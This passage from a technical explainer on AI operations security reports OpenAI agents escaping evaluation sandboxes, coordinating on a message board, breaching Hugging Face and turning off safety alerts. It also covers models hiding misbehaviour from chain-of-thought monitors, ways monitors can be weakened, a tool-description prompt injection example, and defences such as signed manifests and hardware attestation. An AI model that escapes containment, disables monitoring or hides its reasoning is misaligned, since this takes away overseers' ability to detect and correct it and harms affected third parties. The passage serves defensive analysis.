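After the alert of 5 July, OpenAI repaired the server and blocked the routes it had found, but this did not stop agents from looking for others. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and early the next day agents got back on the internet through a previously unknown flaw. The people in charge of incident response had not yet understood that agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered.

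The alerts also lacked the agents' reasoning, which might have explained them, because OpenAI had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding. Its infrastructure tools detected only a scan, an outage and some odd requests. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission, but this did not prevent the later escapes.

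OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false. The company also began developing ways to halt many evaluations at once. On 9 November, it announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on its *Safety* news page.

OpenAI's later analysis suggests that operators with limited staff might do well to review long, unsuccessful attempts first. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and the 198 that no model had ever solved made up 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer.

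OpenAI also tested the safeguards it had left out. In preliminary experiments, Codex's production system prompt and surrounding software reduced agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded attempt that OpenAI tested. Even with a hundredfold reduction, a company running many thousands of agents could see occasional escapes.

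### A replay and a live escape

To test its new monitor, OpenAI replayed the activity recorded in July. The monitor alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have left enough time to intervene.

It is unclear which event counts as the escape in the replay. According to OpenAI's August report, the agents first reached the internet after the server repair at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 76 hours before a Hugging Face server first disclosed confidential data. The 30-hour figure may therefore be measured from a separate escape on the night of 9 July. If so, an alert at first internet contact would have given responders much more time.

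A more serious problem is that OpenAI expanded the monitor after studying this incident, and it acknowledges that hindsight improved its ability to find this type of behaviour. A monitor can do well on a case its designers have studied and still miss a different one. The replay also covers only one incident, so it cannot establish recall, and a replay of harmful activity alone cannot establish how often the monitor would raise false alarms on ordinary evaluations. Diario TI notes that nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of the result.

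An alert would also have had to reach someone who acted on it. The breach began on Saturday, 11 July. Under the paging rules OpenAI described in October, alerts from an ordinary evaluation could page people only during working hours, so if those exclude weekends, an alert that morning would have waited until Monday. The replay's warning came early enough to leave at least part of Friday for a response. But people had investigated the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and the evaluation still continued.

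An escape on 20 September is better evidence because the new monitor was running at the time. A model in training found a way onto the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the team could investigate while the run was still under way.

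The monitor caught this escape under favourable conditions. Although it was a Sunday, the escape happened during frontier training, the only kind of work for which someone can be paged at any hour. It was also another network escape, and OpenAI had just spent two months preparing for that kind of incident. Because OpenAI's account would not include an undetected escape, one detected escape cannot show what share of escapes the monitor catches.

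The alert led OpenAI to pause frontier reinforcement learning until 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models without live internet access.

### Can monitors still read an agent's reasoning?

Two of the monitor's layers read the agent's chain of thought, so they depend on its monitorability, or how well a reader can tell from it what the agent is doing and why. An agent might deliberately keep its plans out of the text. It might also do more of its thinking before it writes anything, which would leave less to read even if the agent weren't trying to hide its plans.

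Tests in March 2026 suggested that models had little deliberate control over their reasoning. Researchers asked them to follow instructions in their chain of thought, such as reasoning about a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. Most models scored below 10%, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 36.1%. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by no more than four percentage points. A model that struggles to keep a single word out of its reasoning would probably also struggle to conceal a plan there throughout a long task.

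The March results may not hold for newer models. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it acknowledged that the model's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, according to SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*. Diario TI reports that OpenAI later said advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals.

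Another possible cause, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, is that OpenAI recently changed its models' architecture so that they can think for longer before producing each token of the chain of thought. This seems to make the models more capable, but may leave less of their thinking in the text.

Training can also teach a model to hide misconduct. OpenAI cites earlier research in which models received lower rewards when their reasoning revealed bad behaviour, and some continued to misbehave but stopped mentioning it in their reasoning. To avoid this, when the monitor flags a training example, OpenAI keeps the example in training and leaves its reward unchanged. The monitor runs separately, so training does not have to wait for its results.

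Under this policy, an agent that cheats without the task's grader noticing is rewarded even if the monitor catches it, and training may strengthen the cheating. Penalising the agent when the monitor catches it could instead produce an agent that cheats and leaves no trace in its reasoning. OpenAI can still repair a faulty task, and its August plan included separate reward models to discourage misbehaviour. If those models read the chain of thought, they could create the same incentive to hide misbehaviour.

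As an agent's written reasoning becomes less informative, operators have to rely more on tool calls, network logs and identity records. These can show that an agent contacted an outside server, regardless of what it wrote beforehand. But they usually reveal an action only once it has begun, and they may not show whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or deliberately ignored them.

An agent with access to the monitoring software may also interfere with it. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing internal coding work had weakened its monitoring and turned off alerts (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts*, 2026). OpenAI had no satisfying explanation and was assessing whether its models had a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. One precaution is to run the monitor where the agent cannot change it. For example, SMARTmania reports that the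 monitor for Codex runs in the service that processes requests to the model.

### Relying on OpenAI's own account

Most of the evidence about this monitor comes from the company that built it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) presents monitoring as one of three ways to measure whether models behave as intended, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. Diario TI notes that the October description of the monitor gives no detection rates. Without recall and false-positive rates, another company cannot judge how many incidents a similar system would miss or how many staff it would need to handle the alerts.

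In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour, and was published with six reports of unexpected or concerning cases. In NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called this a step in the right direction but noted that the process was still internal and voluntary. OpenAI decides which cases to publish, so the number of reports cannot show how common the behaviour is.

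A dispute over dismissals has made some people less willing to rely on OpenAI's account. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees who, according to Understanding AI, had raised concerns about the Hugging Face incident and the readability of models' reasoning. One said managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had invited to investigate the incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. The employees dispute this.

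Outside testers from METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood in July. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the testers had not verified the fixes.

Outside assessors may provide more independent evidence. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they will have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive,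 Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

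## How can an operator check that the approved settings are in force?

A filter or monitor protects a system only while it runs with the settings its operator approved. When agents turned off alerts at OpenAI, they altered software around the model, so a check of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) could not have revealed the change. For the shop's refund agent, these items matter besides the weights:

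| Item | What it controls | A change that could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The agent's standing instructions | Someone deletes the rule to ask for an order number |
| Filter versions and thresholds | Which messages and replies the filters block | A higher threshold lets more attacks through |
| Tool definitions | What the model reads about each tool | A new description tells the model to skip a check |
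| Permissions | Which data and actions the agent's account can reach | The account gains access to payroll |
| Sampling settings | How the server picks each token from the model's probabilities | Improbable tokens introduce errors into amounts |
| Routing | Which server and model handle a request | Some requests go to an outdated model |
| Adapters | Small sets of extra weights that adjust a model for one task | An adapter trained on last year's refund policy stays in use |
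| Serving code | The programs, libraries and compiler settings that run the model | A bug corrupts some replies |

Two systems with the same filter software can behave differently if their settings differ. The October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes how Azure OpenAI customers choose the severity at which the filter blocks text, separately for prompts and replies. Customers with special approval can also choose an "annotate only" mode, which labels harmful text but lets it through.

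### A manifest for the refund agent

A configuration manifest is a signed list of the digests of all these items. To make one, the shop's engineers export each item to a file, compute the file's digest, and add the file's name and digest to the list. They sign the list and then compute a digest of it, which identifies the whole configuration in 64 characters.

The engineers must first agree on a format, because a threshold written as 0.6 in one file and 0.60 in another would give two digests for the same setting. They leave passwords out of the manifest, along with anything that changes with each request, such as the customer's order. The returns policy belongs in it because the policy becomes part of the model's input, and an edit could change who gets a refund.

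*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, recommends signing the whole list of file digests once instead of signing each file. With separate signatures, an engineer could restore last year's output filter alongside this year's model, and both would pass the check even though nobody had approved them together. The individual digests in the list still show which file changed and let a computer check several files at once.

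A valid signature does not show that a manifest is current. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that anything a trusted signer has ever signed will pass the signature check, so an attacker who controls the storage can substitute an older signed version. Digest pinning prevents this. The operator gives the servers the expected digest from a place the attacker cannot write to, and the servers reject any manifest that does not match it.

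The shop also has to decide who may sign manifests. If the engineer who edits the system prompt can sign a new manifest alone, the signature adds little protection against that engineer.

If the shop rents its model, it can compute digests only for its own side of the system. For the model, it can record only the name and version that the developer reports, and perhaps supplement these with statistical tests of the model's outputs.

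### Names, versions and digests

Someone who labels content can usually move the label to other content later. The example in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* starts from a software package labelled "latest", which will mean a different package after the next release. Kliukovkin found the same weakness in how servers commonly fetch models. When the servers start, they download whatever is at a storage address, so a change to the content there reaches every new server without anyone editing the shop's settings. Looking up the address and approving the result in advance doesn't solve this, because the content can change before the download.

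People also mistype labels. IBM's *Signature verification*, which explains how to check the company's signed Granite models, tells readers to install version 1.0.1 of the checking tool, but its command installs version 1.1.1.

Some labels don't identify a single file even when used correctly. "Q4_K_M" names a common way to compress a model to about four bits per weight, but two publishers can apply it to the same model and produce different files. A digest depends only on a file's content, so it would distinguish them. A manifest can still include labels to help people read it, as long as the software compares the digests.

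### Looking for drift

Drift is any difference, intended or not, between the approved configuration and the running one. A program detects it by recomputing the digests and comparing them with the manifest. CoSAI recommends checking a model just before loading it into memory. The program should repeat the comparison whenever someone changes a setting.

Checks at those moments can miss later changes. Kliukovkin notes that another program with access to the same storage could modify a model after the check. If only the program serving the model restarts, it may load the modified files without another check. An operator can reduce this risk by repeating the comparison every few minutes. It also has to cover the settings the running program holds in memory, because someone can change those settings without changing the file on disk.

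Kliukovkin has proposed built-in checks for KServe, a widely used platform for running models. In the strict mode, a server refuses to start if the digest differs, the signature is missing, or the checking program crashes. All three conditions matter because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. Such an attacker can still keep servers from starting, which Kliukovkin accepts as the lesser harm. A second mode only warns operators, which helps them introduce the checks gradually but does not protect them from tampering.

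The checks need not take long. In Kliukovkin's tests, a 140 GB model took 37 minutes to download. Computing its digest during the download added less than 0.1% to that time, while reading the files again afterwards added 53%. But the test machine downloaded only about 63 MB per second, so the added time could be more noticeable with faster storage. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that ordinary processors are too slow to recheck models of a terabyte or more at every stage of their development. It proposes computing the digests on graphics processors and rechecking only the parts that have changed.

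The server that handles a request should attach the digest of its own manifest to the log entry. If a customer complains about a refund three weeks later, the shop can look up which prompt, filters and permissions were in force. A program at the front of the system should not add the digest, because it can record only which configuration the request was supposed to reach. An operator could still attach the approved digest to any reply, so outsiders need proof from the hardware.

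### Signed models

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains a standard for signing models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that lists every file in a model with its digest and carries one signature over the list. The list can cover the weights, configuration files, datasets and tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The signature is a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage their models.

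Publishers can sign with their own key or use Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived certificates tied to the publisher's login. CoSAI notes that attackers who obtain a long-lived key can sign malicious files with it, and short-lived certificates reduce that risk. To verify a model, the shop recomputes the digests of the files on its disk, compares them with the list and checks that the signature comes from the expected publisher. It can then add the model to its own manifest.

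Some large publishers have adopted the standard. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, that signs models automatically on upload.

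Fewer users seem to check the signatures. NVIDIA's deployment software automatically compares downloaded files with their expected digests, but customers have to run a series of commands to verify the signature. Kliukovkin reports that checking signatures when a server downloads a model is still generally manual, although Red Hat distributes an add-on that automates part of it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Nguyen, Le and colleagues examined more than 5,000 open-source projects that refer to models flagged as unsafe, and found no evidence that any of them verified where a model came from. Projects that use flagged models may be less careful than most, so the result may not apply to operators in general.

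The file that a publisher signs may also differ from the one that runs. Many people who run models on their own machines use quantized copies, which store the weights with fewer bits to save memory and are often made by a third party. Whoever makes the copy can sign it, but the signature would be just as valid if they had tampered with the model while compressing it. To rule out tampering, a user would have to repeat the compression from the signed original and get an identical file.

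Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked at the 200 most-downloaded collections of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. None of the 198 that qualified for the study recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used to make the files, and the format has no field for them. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate the compressed files for four of the collections. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the Q4_K_M files. After they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact compression used for each part, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on one type of processor and five of eight on another.

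The shop can protect its own deployment more easily by testing a particular quantized file and putting that file's digest in the manifest, which ensures that the tested file is the one that runs. If it also wants to know that the file is a faithful copy of the publisher's model, it can quantize the signed original itself. The shop would have to test the file in either case because, as CoSAI points out, a signature doesn't guarantee that a model is accurate, fair or robust.

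### Tool definitions that change after approval

An agent determines what a tool does from its definition, which contains a name, a plain-language description and a list of inputs. Agents often fetch these definitions from other companies' servers, for example through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The model processes the description alongside its instructions, so anyone who edits the description can influence the agent. For example, after an operator approves a parcel-tracking tool that looks harmless, someone could add an instruction to its description to include the customer's payment details in every query.

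To pin a tool definition, the shop computes a digest of its full text at approval, then computes it again each time the agent connects and compares the two. If the definition has changed, or the server offers an unapproved tool, the agent can't use that tool until someone reviews it. Even a corrected spelling mistake triggers a review, so the software should show the reviewer the old and new text side by side.

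Pinning doesn't cover the program behind the definition. The tracking company can change what its server does, or return a reply containing a prompt injection, while the definition stays the same. The shop still has to screen tool results and limit the data the agent can send.

The shop can also pin the code of any tool that runs on its own machines. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* applies OMS to skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. The signature covers the entire folder, so checking it can detect changes to scripts as well as instructions.

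### Checks on live traffic

Matching digests show that the right filter is installed, but requests may still not pass through it. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, a flag kept the existing classifiers from blocking anything. A filter can also fail briefly. Microsoft stated in 2024 that if its filter was down or too slow, the request would complete without filtering. The application would receive the usual success code with an error marker inside the response, and if it did not check for the marker, it would treat the unfiltered reply like any other.

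To find such failures, the shop can regularly send harmless test inputs that each guardrail must stop.

| Guardrail | Harmless test | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Request a test customer's order without logging in | The system refuses |
| Input filter | Send a fixed sentence that engineers have set the filter to block | The filter blocks it and raises an alert |
| Output filter | Ask about a test order whose notes contain a fake card number | The filter blocks the reply |
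| Permission check | Ask the refund tool for $150 on a $149 test order | The tool refuses and logs the attempt |

The permission test should call the refund tool directly. If a tester instead asked the agent for the extra dollar, the model might refuse by itself, and the test would pass even if the permission check were missing. Similarly, the message that tests the output filter must be harmless enough to get past the input filter.

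The tests should use the same routes as customers, on every channel, since a special test account may have different settings. They must also be frequent enough to find a fault that affects only some servers. If 0.8% of requests reach a faulty server and each test is routed independently, the shop needs 373 tests for a 95% chance (1 − 0.992³⁷³) of reaching one. If the fault affects 16% of requests, 18 tests are enough.

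An operator can find rare gaps without test messages by comparing the number of calls the model answers with the number of verdicts each filter returns. Suppose that in one day the model answers 400,000 calls, the input filter returns 400,000 verdicts, and the output filter returns 397,000. About 3,000 replies have gone out unchecked, and sorting them by channel may show that they all came from a newly added chat window. The operator should count verdicts instead of attempts to call the filter, since an attempt may time out. The operator should also match verdicts to individual requests, because if a filter checks some replies twice, the totals could hide the ones it skipped.

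The count of model calls should come from the model server or the developer's bill. If it came from the gateway, the program that requests are supposed to pass through, a request that bypassed it would be missing from both counts.

Engineers can also search for such direct routes. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026), the notes to a podcast for software testers, warns that a background task may still have permission to call the model directly. The shop can list every account and key that can reach the model, then try a direct call from each part of its system. Every call that bypasses the gateway should fail.

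The operator also needs a rule for what happens when a guardrail fails. AI in Testing Daily recommends that the application stop safely and log the failure, and that testers simulate an outage to confirm it does. Stopping protects the shop from unfiltered replies, but it leaves customers without answers until the filter is working again. During the outage, the shop could show prewritten answers to common questions and hold refunds for its staff.

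The same podcast notes suggest running a new filter in a mode that only logs its verdicts before letting it block anything. The manifest should record that mode, since a filter left in it by mistake would otherwise look correctly installed.

### The change to Grok's system prompt

xAI's May 2025 incident involved a change to a single item in the table at the start of this section. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's statement. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone modified the system prompt of the Grok bot that answers users on the social network X. The new text directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up South African racial politics in unrelated conversations.

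xAI did not say when it noticed the change. Users had complained publicly within a day, and according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, Grok seemed to behave normally the day after the incident. xAI's explanation came less than 43 hours after the change, judging by the time of Bloomberg Law's report, which also says that the company had reversed the modification. Detection therefore took less than 43 hours, and may have taken only minutes.

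Comparing the running prompt with a signed manifest would have found the mismatch at the next check, possibly within minutes, and could have blocked the new prompt before any user saw its effects. This assumes that whoever made the change could neither sign a new manifest nor disable the comparison. A check that ran only as part of xAI's review process would probably not have helped, because the change bypassed that process.

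A live test could have been a second defence. Grok made the same unrelated claims so often that a few routine questions about subjects such as sport or software would probably have exposed the problem. xAI's remedies included a 24-hour team that watches for bad answers that automated systems miss. Such a team can shorten an incident but notices it only after Grok has started giving bad answers.

### Anthropic's three serving faults

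The faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025 are harder to detect with a manifest, because Anthropic's own engineers introduced them through ordinary changes.

| Fault | Introduced | Fixed or rolled back | Check most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests sent to servers set up for long inputs | 5 August | From 4 September, after 30 days | Comparing each request's manifest digest with the expected one |
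| Misconfiguration that produced out-of-place characters | 25 August | 2 September, after 8 days | Scanning replies to fixed English questions |
| Compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Comparing the live model's token choices with those of a trusted copy |

Anthropic gives no exact detection dates. Users began to complain in early August, and the company opened an investigation late in the month, about three weeks after the routing error began. It finished fixing the error on all cloud platforms on 18 September. About 30% of users of the coding agent Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more severely, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first.

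In the routing error, every server could have matched its own approved manifest while receiving requests meant for another type, so a check of the files could have passed. If each log entry had included the digest of the server that answered, a program could have compared it with the digest expected for a short request. Even with only 0.8% of traffic misrouted, this comparison would have found a steady stream of mismatches from the first day.

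The digests would also have made the complaints easier to interpret. Suppose 1% of users normally complain, and 20% do when the wrong server answers. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate rises only to 1.15%, which could pass for normal variation. Grouping the complaints by digest would reveal the 20% rate for the wrong server. Anthropic says it lacked a clear way to connect the complaints to its recent changes. When complaints spiked on 29 August, the company did not at first link them to that day's change in how it distributed requests.

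The misconfiguration might have passed a manifest check too, since its digest would have matched if it was part of an approved release. But a test that checked the answers to English questions for Thai or Chinese characters could have found it, and Anthropic has since added such tests to its deployment process.

The compiler bug was the hardest to find. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a related problem. They removed it the following August because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper bug in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. The code gave correct results on ordinary processors, but on Google's TPU chips the results depended on how many requests the server handled together, which operations ran before and after, and whether debugging tools were on.

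A test on an idle server could therefore have missed the bug. An operator would have had the best chance of catching it by sending fixed prompts to the live servers under normal load and comparing the most probable tokens with those from a slower, exact version of the calculation. Small differences between chips are normal, so the operator would have needed to ignore cases where the top tokens were almost equally probable and look for cases where a token that was clearly the most probable was missing. Anthropic later switched the live system to the exact calculation, accepting a slight loss of efficiency.

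## How can hardware prove which model is loaded?

An operator's own software can report the digest of the approved configuration manifest even when a different configuration is running. An outsider can trust the report only if it comes from something the operator cannot rewrite, such as the processor.

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each isolate a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes three protections that such hardware provides. The hardware encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host never has, detects tampering with that memory, and signs a statement, called an attestation, of which software it loaded at launch.

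### From power-on to a signed statement

The standard terms come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. An attester is a machine that produces evidence about itself. A verifier checks the evidence, and a relying party uses the verifier's result to decide whether to trust the machine. If the shop rents a server for its refund agent, the server is the attester and the shop is the relying party. The verifier can be a program on the shop's own computers or an outside service.

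The evidence builds up as the machine starts. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, firmware in read-only memory runs first. Before it starts the bootloader, the program that finds the operating system, it computes the bootloader's digest. The bootloader then does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel can do the same for an application. Each digest goes into a register that software can extend but not overwrite:

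new value = H(old value ‖ digest of the next program)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two values end to end. If someone has replaced the kernel, the bootloader adds the false kernel's digest to the register before that kernel runs. The false kernel can then add more values, but nobody knows a practical way to find one that would restore the expected result.

Each measurement is only as reliable as the program that made it. Nothing measures the first firmware to run, so the manufacturer has to vouch for it.

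Once the machine is running, the check takes four steps:

1. The verifier sends the machine a fresh challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The processor signs the measurements and the challenge with a private key that the manufacturer has certified.
3. The verifier checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificates. It also confirms that the statement contains its own challenge, since the operator might otherwise replay an old statement, and that the measurements match the published values for the approved software.
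4. If everything matches, the relying party sends its data or releases a key.

The relying party can also be the company that owns the model. In NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the weights arrive on the server encrypted. A separate key service releases the decryption key only after verifying the server's evidence, so a developer can run a model on another company's machines without letting that company's administrators copy it.

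### The graphics processor and the connection

Most of a model's computation runs on a graphics processor (GPU), which has its own firmware and memory that the main processor's measurements do not cover. A correctly attested virtual machine could therefore send weights and customers' messages to a GPU with debugging still enabled, where the host could read them.

For this reason, NVIDIA's H100 GPU has its own identity key and produces its own attestation. Birkholz and colleagues call a machine with several attesters a composite device. One lead attester collects the evidence from the others. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a commercial service that works this way. The service's clients confirm that the virtual machine does not allow debugging, that the GPU started with debugging disabled, and that the GPU's confidential mode is on.

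Operators can also attach a GPU that lacks these features to a protected virtual machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) warns that this approach is not fully secure, because the data travels to the GPU unencrypted.

Even complete evidence can come from a different machine than the one the shop is connected to. Someone could place a computer between the shop and the attested server that forwards the shop's challenge to the server and passes the genuine evidence back. If the shop then sends its customers' messages to that computer, the evidence does not protect them. An ordinary website certificate does not solve this problem, because it identifies the server's owner but not the server's software.

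The remedy is to bind the connection to the attested machine. Software inside the trusted execution environment generates a key pair, keeps the private key in protected memory and places the public key in the statement that the processor signs. The shop encrypts its messages with that public key, so only the attested machine can read them. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026), an IETF working-group draft, treats this binding as essential and cites a serious vulnerability catalogued in 2026 that arises without it. The draft also recommends keeping the ordinary certificate, so the shop knows both whose server it has reached and what the server is running.

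### Checking the weights block by block

The launch measurement usually does not include an AI model's weights, because the server loads them from disk after the virtual machine has started. Even if the server checks the file's digest just before loading, a malicious host could change the disk between the check and the load.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves models from trusted execution environments, closes this gap with a tool called Modelwrap. Modelwrap uses a hash tree (also called a Merkle tree) to check every piece of the weights when the server reads it. To build the tree, Modelwrap divides the weights into 4-kilobyte blocks and computes a 32-byte digest of each. It packs each group of 128 digests into a new block, computes that block's digest, and repeats until a single root digest remains.

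For weights of 140 gigabytes, the tree has these levels:

| Level | Blocks |
|---|---|
| Weights | 34,179,688 |
| Digests of the weight blocks | 267,029 |
| Digests of those digest blocks | 2,087 |
| Next level | 17 |
| Top block, whose digest is the root | 1 |

To check one block of weights, the server needs only the five blocks on the path from it to the root, about 20 kilobytes. If a single bit in a block changes, the block's digest no longer matches the one stored above it. An attacker who also changed the stored digest would cause a mismatch at the next level, and so on up to the root.

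Tinfoil includes the root digest in the kernel's launch settings, which the processor measures. A standard part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity then checks every block read from the disk against that digest. If the check fails, the program serving the model gets a read error instead of the block. The attestation therefore covers both the expected root digest and the code that enforces it, even though the processor takes its measurements before any weights are loaded.

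Anyone can repeat the calculation for a public model by downloading the same version from Hugging Face, running Modelwrap and comparing root digests. Customers cannot do this if the weights are private. They can still see whether the root digest has changed, which would reveal an unannounced substitution, but they have to trust the company about which model the digest belongs to.

The hash tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the files. Preparing the 554-gigabyte model Kimi K2 took Tinfoil 13 minutes and 25 seconds, which it only has to do once. Loading from a fast disk took about 80% longer with the checks on. The checks don't slow down the model's answers, because the server normally reads the weights only once.

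### Weights in memory

dm-verity checks the weights only when the server reads them from disk, so it stops protecting them once they are in the GPU's memory. Modelwrap proves which weights the server was able to load, which is less than the proof of "exactly what model is running" that Tinfoil promises in the title of its article. Whether the weights stay the same after loading depends on the attested software and the hardware.

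A fault that flips one bit of a weight would leave the root digest in the attestation correct, whether the effect is negligible or severe. Many models store each weight in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. If a weight is 0.01, flipping the lowest fraction bit changes it by less than 1%, which nobody is likely to notice. Flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, to about 3.4 × 10³⁶, which could ruin every answer that depends on it.

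Error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair small faults, handles most accidental bit flips. An operator can also have the GPU periodically recompute the weights' digests in place, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* proposes for checks during development. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes another test, in which the GPU is given a calculation that it can finish in time only if the expected weights are already in its memory. Such a test could expose a substituted model, but it would probably miss a single flipped bit, because a test that used a random 1% of the weights would have only a 1% chance of including the damaged one.

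Software can also change after launch. Gloria Z points out that someone who compromised the running kernel could alter programs or settings that the launch measurement had covered. A fresh attestation might not reveal this, because the processor might sign the same launch measurements again with a new challenge. Ideally, a relying party could check that any change to an attested machine's configuration follows a policy it accepts, but Mihalcea knows of no current system that guarantees this. Frequent checks of the running configuration shorten the period in which a change could go unnoticed but cannot eliminate it.

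### Anthropic's, Apple's and Cohere's designs

Three published designs use attestation for somewhat different purposes.

| | Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Reference design from June 2025 | Service announced in 2024 | Commercial service |
| Main aim | Keep weights and customers' data from the other parties | Keep users' requests from Apple | Keep customers' data from Cohere and the host |
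| Who checks the evidence | The key service and, optionally, the customer | The user's device | A program on the customer's side, or Intel's attestation service |
| How outsiders can examine the software | Shared or open source code, with reproducible builds as one option | Software images listed in a public log | Open source code, reproducible builds and signed, published measurements |

Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic describe a design for three parties who do not trust one another: the model's owner, the customer and the company that owns the servers. The protected program sends a key service an attestation that contains a new public key. The key service checks the attestation, then uses the public key to encrypt the weights' decryption key, so only the attested program can decrypt the weights.

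The protected program is a general loader that can run many models, so its measurement doesn't identify the model. The owner knows which weights it released a key for, but a customer who checked only the loader's measurement would not. Adding a root digest like Modelwrap's to the attestation would let the customer check which weights were loaded.

The key service is a weak point as well. Anyone who can edit its access rules can release the weights to a different program. The owner also has to withdraw access from retired versions of the loader, because an old version with a known security flaw would still produce a genuine attestation.

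Apple built Private Cloud Compute for requests too demanding for a phone to handle. The phone encrypts a request only for servers whose attested software matches an image in a public log, and Apple publishes the images so that researchers can examine them. Apple can add to the log but cannot alter or remove an entry without leaving evidence. The log makes it difficult to prepare a special version that spies on one user, because the user's phone would reject the image unless it was in the log, where anyone could find it. Researchers would still have to examine the image to find the malicious code. Such a log identifies a model only if the measured images include the weights or their digest.

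Cohere gives its customers a program that checks the servers before sending them anything. On AMD processors, this program issues its own challenge and examines the evidence itself, though it relies on NVIDIA's service for the GPU. On Intel processors, Intel's attestation service checks the evidence and gives the server a signed token, valid for a few minutes, to show to customers. RFC 9334 calls the first arrangement the background-check model and the second the passport model. Mihalcea notes that a background check gives the freshest evidence, while a passport works better for large services. However, an outsider who runs the verifier in a background check learns which customers are contacting which servers.

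Cohere's list of measured items includes the firmware, the kernel, the program that serves the model, and the GPU's firmware and driver, but the weights are not on it. Customers who care which model answers them should therefore ask whether the measured program accepts only one set of weights. Cohere says its frequent checks reflect the environment's current state, but as Mihalcea's draft explains, fresh evidence can still miss changes made since launch if nothing has measured them.

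### A receipt for each answer

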